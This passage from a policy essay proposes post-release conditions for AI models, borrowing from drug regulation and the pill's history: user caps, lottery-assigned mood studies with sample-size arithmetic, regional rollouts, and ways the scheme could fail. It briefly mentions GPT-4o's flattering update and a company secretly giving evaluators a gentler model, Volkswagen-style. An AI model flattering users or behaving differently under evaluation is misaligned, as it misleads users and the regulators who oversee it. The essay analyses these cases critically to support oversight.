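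If waiting for harm data delayed only public release, a company could keep developing its next models. Users would be, say, three months behind, but the gap would not grow with each generation, and the country's technical lead would hardly change. The company would lose sales, though, and some users might move to a Chinese model or to an American rival that had not waited.

This is why a single company is unlikely to wait several months for evidence about its users when its closest competitors are only a few months behind. Amodei draws the same conclusion about his own proposals: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

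## What would an AI release with follow-up conditions look like?

Since 2023, several organisations have set out what a law on AI releases could require. Most started from how regulators approve drugs or aircraft, and the early designs cover the decision to release a model in more detail than the years after its release.

### The designs so far

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) proposes the system closest to the FDA's. The institute, a British research body, interviewed 20 experts and compared general-purpose AI models with the FDA's riskiest class of medical devices. It wants a regulator to approve each model just before its wide release, using evidence from the developer and outside auditors. Until there are enough auditors, the developer could release the model to a small group, such as vetted researchers. After approval, users would have an easy way to complain,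 an ombudsman would record harms, and companies would have to restrict, suspend or retire a model that proved harmful.

The institute admits that the FDA focuses on risks to life and does not cover harm to society as a whole. It suggests filling that gap with impact assessments that the public can comment on and with independent monitoring of AI's social effects. The monitoring matters more, because an assessment written before release can only list effects that someone has already thought of.

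In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute, an American research group, argues that FDA-style testing works best on a particular application, such as a hiring tool, because testers know what the tool is for. Nobody can list in advance everything people will do with a general-purpose model, so the institute suggests looking at how financial regulators treat risks to a whole system. It also wants developers to prove that their products bring benefits. The paper takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency. Its most useful observation here is that a regulator has the most influence over a company that still needs permission to sell, and that the FDA's ability to act falls sharply once a drug is on the market.

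*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a system based on aircraft certification. A company would need permission even to train a model using more than a set amount of computing power. It would then agree on a list of requirements with the regulator and show that the model met each one before deploying it. After deployment, the regulator would repeat some tests, collect incident reports and inspect the company, and it could suspend or revoke the certificate. Certificates would not need regular renewal, because the technology changes so quickly. This saves work, but the regulator would have to act against a company that stopped cooperating, as the FDA had to with Makena.

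Newer proposals focus more on what happens after release. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that companies test their models with a typical adult in mind, although children and old people may react quite differently. They want outside evaluators to monitor each age group against its own baseline, since a long session may mean little in an adult but suggest dependence in a 14-year-old. They admit that this could confuse the effects of age with differences between generations.

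*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system in which anyone affected by an AI product can report a bad experience, and an organisation looks for patterns in the reports.

| Design | Before release | After release | Social effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Approval by a regulator | Complaints, an ombudsman, a duty to restrict or retire harmful models | Added to fill a gap in the FDA model |
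| AI Now Institute | Approval suits applications better than general models | More active monitoring | Suggests learning from financial regulation |
| *Certified Safe* | Permission to train and to deploy | Repeat tests, incident reports, inspections | No long study of users among these duties |
| Williams and Scurrell | Outside testing | Continuous monitoring by age group | Dependence, lost skills, replaced relationships |
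| Dai and colleagues | None | Reports from the public | Whatever people notice and report |

American politics has moved towards something narrower. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reports that in July 2026 the White House was reviewing a plan for a standards body like the one Demis Hassabis had proposed. The article, whose three writers include two former AI officials, warns that the public would not trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear and did not examine jobs, privacy and inequality.

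### Conditions drawn from the pill's history

Suppose a company wants to give its chatbot, which has 800 million users, a warmer personality and a permanent memory of every conversation. A regulator could approve the update on conditions that address what went wrong with the pill.

The release would start with a cap on the number of users. Doctors and patients could get round the two-year limit on the pill, but a company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can enforce a limit through user accounts. Capping the number of users makes more sense than limiting how long each person may use the product, because the risk of clots turned out not to depend on how long a woman had taken the pill. Suppose the company may offer the new personality to one million accounts in the first year, and it raises the share of users who start treatment for depression from 2 per cent a year to 2.46 per cent.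 That would mean 4,600 extra cases, whereas without the cap there could be 3.7 million. Some people will get round the cap by opening second accounts, and identity checks to stop them would require users to give up some privacy.

Unlike the 1960 approval, this one would also name a study and its deadline. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, suggests field tests that begin small and expand, as drug trials do, and gives effects on mental health as an example of what they could measure. The cap makes such a test easier to run, an advantage that Makena's second trial lacked. If more people want the new personality than the cap allows, the company can hold a lottery among volunteers, give the winners the new version and ask the others to keep the old one for a year.

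The study would count low mood and loneliness as outcomes from the beginning, whereas researchers in the pill's first trials treated the depression that women reported as a nuisance. Researchers would measure participants' mood before the lottery and every month afterwards, including those who stopped using the chatbot, to avoid the healthy-user bias in many studies of the pill.

A study of mood will still miss harms that its designers didn't expect, much as a study designed to find only cancers would have missed clots. Open-ended reports would help, because users or their relatives could describe in their own words what had gone wrong. The body collecting the reports would decide in advance which patterns required action. Dai and colleagues compare this with the American reporting system for vaccines, where officials investigate a reaction if they receive more reports of it than its usual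 frequency would predict. They add that social media isn't enough on its own, because a harm to a small group may never go viral. Complaints about GPT-4o's flattery spread quickly because it affected nearly everyone and made funny screenshots.

Public complaints can still give early warning. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) used software to sort 137,154 posts from the main ChatGPT forum on Reddit by subject, and tracked how common each subject was. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, or becoming attached to it, began rising soon after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. The paper's monitoring method could have detected the rise by October 2024, six months before the flattering update made news. However, the method was applied to past data, and a team watching at the time would have had to decide which of many trends deserved attention. Reddit's users are also younger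 and more often male than the public, and a rise in posts about attachment doesn't show that attachment harmed anyone.

The company will probably update its model many times during the year. Both groups should receive every update, so that only the chatbot's personality and memory differ between them. Researchers can then pool results across versions, as British investigators did with brands of the pill. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes a proposal by Rosenthal and colleagues to let medical AI change during a trial under the trial's own rules. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that the FDA already lets makers of medical software agree some future changes with it in advance. A change outside the agreed list, such as letting the chatbot send users the first message, would need a new study. Researchers would also need to record which version each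 person used each day, because a pooled average could hide a few bad days like those of April 2025.

Independent researchers would need access to the data, which they lacked in 1960 because the FDA kept Searle's application secret. AI companies still disclose little such information. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites a 2024 index of developers' openness, in which they averaged 15 per cent for information about their models' effects on users and others. In the hypothetical case, the company would pay for the study, an outside team would run it, and other researchers could check the results on a secure system. The Council on Foreign Relations paper recommends going further and keeping all industry money away from the people who define "safe". It compares companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 crisis.

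Then someone has to decide what the results will trigger, preferably before seeing them. Otherwise officials may interpret the same reports in opposite ways, as DeFelice and Trees did with the clots. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026), a plan for AI in hospitals, calls for triggers set in advance for suspending or retiring a system. For the new personality, a clear rise in depression could oblige the company to withdraw it. If the study ruled out a rise as large as 23 per cent, the regulator would raise the cap. If it did neither, the cap would stay the same, because a study too small to find a harm should not count as evidence of safety. Researchers could look at the results after six months, but they would need stronger evidence to stop the study then, since repeated checks increase the chance of a false alarm.

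Finally, permission would lapse if the company missed the deadline. The regulator could grant an extension, but would have to publish its reasons. Makena, by contrast, stayed on sale while its maker contested the withdrawal. An expiry date is not enough by itself, since drug studies in Europe have run late despite yearly renewals. The cap adds a stronger incentive because the company would still need approval to reach the other 799 million accounts. The AI Now Institute finds that a regulator has most power while a company is still seeking approval.

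Users should get some notice before they lose the personality, since participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues grew sadder as it neared its end.

### A hypothetical study of depression

Suppose that 2 per cent of people with the old personality start treatment for depression in a year, and that the new one raises this by 23 per cent, the increase in antidepressant use found among Danish women on the combined pill. The study then has to tell 2 per cent from 2.46 per cent. For a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, the number of people needed is:

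people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

This is the formula used earlier for a stroke trial, with a small correction because depression is more common than stroke. With p₁ = 0.02 and p₂ = 0.0246, it becomes:

7.84 × 0.0436 ÷ 0.0046² ≈ 16,000

After a year, about 323 people in the comparison group and 397 in the group with the new personality would have started treatment.

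If a fifth of each group stops answering the researchers, the company has to recruit 20,000 people per group to end up with 16,000. Other participants will stop using the new personality but keep answering. The researchers should still count them in the group the lottery assigned them to, because leaving them out would bring back healthy-user bias, but including them will dilute the personality's measured effect.

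Rival chatbots dilute it from the other side. Some people who lose the lottery will find a similar companion elsewhere. If a share d of the first group gives up the new personality, and a share c of the comparison group uses a rival product that is just as harmful, the difference between the groups shrinks to:

0.46 × (1 − d − c) percentage points

The number of people needed grows roughly with the square of that shrinkage, so halving the difference takes about four times as many people.

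| What happens during the year | Difference, percentage points | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps to the plan | 0.46 | 16,000 |
| 20% of each group stops answering | 0.46 | 20,000 |
| 20% of the first group gives up the new personality | 0.37 | 25,000 |
| The same, and 30% of the comparison group uses a rival | 0.23 | 65,000 |
| The same, and 20% of each group stops answering | 0.23 | 82,000 |

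The last row makes the pessimistic assumption that people who give up the personality do so at once and lose all the added risk. Even then, the study would need about 163,000 people in total, or one in 4,900 of the company's users. A company with a million users would have to recruit one in six of them, which it probably couldn't do, so small companies might have to run a joint study.

Recruiting more people does not help if those who stop answering are the ones who became depressed. In the 16,000-person version, the groups differ by 74 cases. If 74 of the 397 people who started treatment in the first group dropped out, and nobody else did, the new personality would look harmless.

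Treatment is an imperfect measure of depression, because a chatbot that encourages unhappy users to see a doctor could put more of them in treatment without making anyone more depressed. A symptom questionnaire would help distinguish a rise in depression from a rise in treatment, and it would require fewer people. With about 6,300 people per group, the study could detect an average shift of 0.05 standard deviations in symptom scores, but an average can hide serious harm to a few people.

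The comparison is also only with the old personality. If that one already makes people depressed, this study will not find out.

### Jobs, schools and public debate

A lottery among individuals can't measure what a model does to employment, because a fall in hiring hurts the comparison group too. The same problem applies to effects on schools and public debate, because pupils share a classroom and voters read the same news. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes such effects as diffuse and difficult to study or forecast. The California report points out that people also can't opt out of them.

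Releasing a product region by region could reveal some of these effects. Suppose a country has 40 regions and a lottery decides which ten get a new AI tool each quarter, so that all of them have it within a year. Researchers could then compare hiring or exam results in regions that have the tool with results in regions still waiting for it. Medical researchers call this a stepped-wedge design. Access to the pill also spread unevenly among the American states, but here the rollout would be planned and its exact dates recorded.

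The number of regions matters much more than the number of people in them, because people in one region share an economy and a school system. If m is the number of people studied in each region, and ρ is the share of the variation in an outcome that lies between regions, each region provides about as much information as this many unrelated people:

m ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Suppose ρ is one in a thousand. A region of 100,000 people then provides about as much information as 990 unrelated people, and a region of a million provides about as much as 999. A simple comparison that needed 16,000 unrelated people per group would need about 17 regions in each group, however large the regions were. Comparing each region with its own past can reduce that number, but a study in a country with five large regions would still provide little information.

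Staggering a release by region would also miss some effects. A company with offices everywhere may change its hiring nationally as soon as one office has the tool, and a comparison between regions would not show that. People can disguise their location online, and national political debate crosses regional boundaries. Three months per step is too short to see whether a shortage of beginners becomes a shortage of experienced staff. A slower schedule might show it, but the last regions would wait longer for any benefits. The method seems best suited to schools, where local authorities decide which software pupils use and already record their results.

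### How the scheme could fail

The most predictable failure is that the study will be late, as about half of the confirmatory trials for drugs with accelerated approval have been. Setting a date when permission expires only works if the regulator will enforce it against a product that millions of people like. The cap makes enforcement easier by limiting the number of users.

A company could also cheat. Volkswagen fitted 11 million cars with software that cut their emissions only during laboratory tests, and *Certified Safe* uses the case as a warning. An AI company might give study participants a gentler version than everyone else gets. Inspectors could look for this by opening ordinary accounts without telling the company. But *Certified Safe* says that a company secretly substituting another model, or using an unapproved one internally, is among the hardest problems to solve.

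Enforcement also takes staff and money. The Ada Lovelace Institute points to Britain's aviation regulator, which has more than 1,000 employees and £140 million in revenue, and suggests that large developers could pay part of the cost. The AI Now Institute warns about that arrangement because the FDA negotiates with drug companies over how it spends their fees. It also expects American companies to fight a new regulator in court, where they might argue that compulsory disclosure violates their freedom of speech. After a Supreme Court ruling in June 2024, judges no longer have to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, so Congress would have to spell out powers such as the cap and the lapse of permission.

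Privacy is a harder conflict, because better evidence requires more private information. The company has a user's conversations with the chatbot, but the record of whether that user started treatment is held separately by a clinic. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) identifies this kind of split as an obstacle to monitoring AI after release. Researchers could link the records with participants' consent, remove names and keep the data on a secure system. But people who refuse may differ from those who agree, and a leak of intimate conversations matched to medical records would itself be a serious harm.

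People may stop filing incident reports if the reports can be used against them. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares AI monitoring with drug and aviation safety, reporting in aviation works best when it is separate from liability. That separation encourages honesty, but an injured user may need the same reports to win a lawsuit. A regulator could protect employees who report a problem without protecting the company that caused it.

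Some users will move to products outside the scheme. A person refused the warm personality may choose a foreign company's companion with no cap, no study and weaker safeguards. The regulated product could then look safe partly because the most vulnerable users had gone elsewhere. Strict limits on a mildly risky product could leave people worse off if the alternatives are much more dangerous, so the regulator would need to know what people do when they can't get access.

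Most of these conditions would not work for a model whose weights anyone can download. There are no accounts to cap, and no one can enforce an expired permission on a stranger's computer. The developer would have to run the study on a version hosted on its own machines before publishing the weights. Websites that host models could remove one that proved harmful, as the Ada Lovelace Institute recommends, but existing copies would remain. A study of the hosted version would also provide little evidence about how people might modify the model after downloading it.

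### What a company could do alone

Much of this needs no new law. A company can already assign a new feature by lottery, publish the study plan and its deadline before release, invite open-ended complaints and give an outside team the right to publish whatever it finds. It can announce in advance what result would make it withdraw the feature. These promises would be more credible if breaking them had consequences. Williams and Scurrell want investors and insurers to demand independent evidence, and school authorities could refuse to buy a tutoring product until its maker delivers a promised study.

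Other parts need the force of law. A company can't bind itself to an expiry date on its permission, because it could grant itself an extension. It also can't force hospitals to share records or rivals to accept the same cap and delay. Even the European Union, which requires models to be monitored after release, sets no deadline for reporting the results of a particular study. Regulators could build on the incident reports that Europe and California already require. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests classifying each kind of harm as newly emerging, spreading quickly or established, and ordering audits when it crosses a set threshold.

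Releasing AI region by region depends most on a law that covers every company. If one company delayed its release in a region by nine months while its competitors sold similar tools there, researchers could no longer use that region to see what happens without AI.
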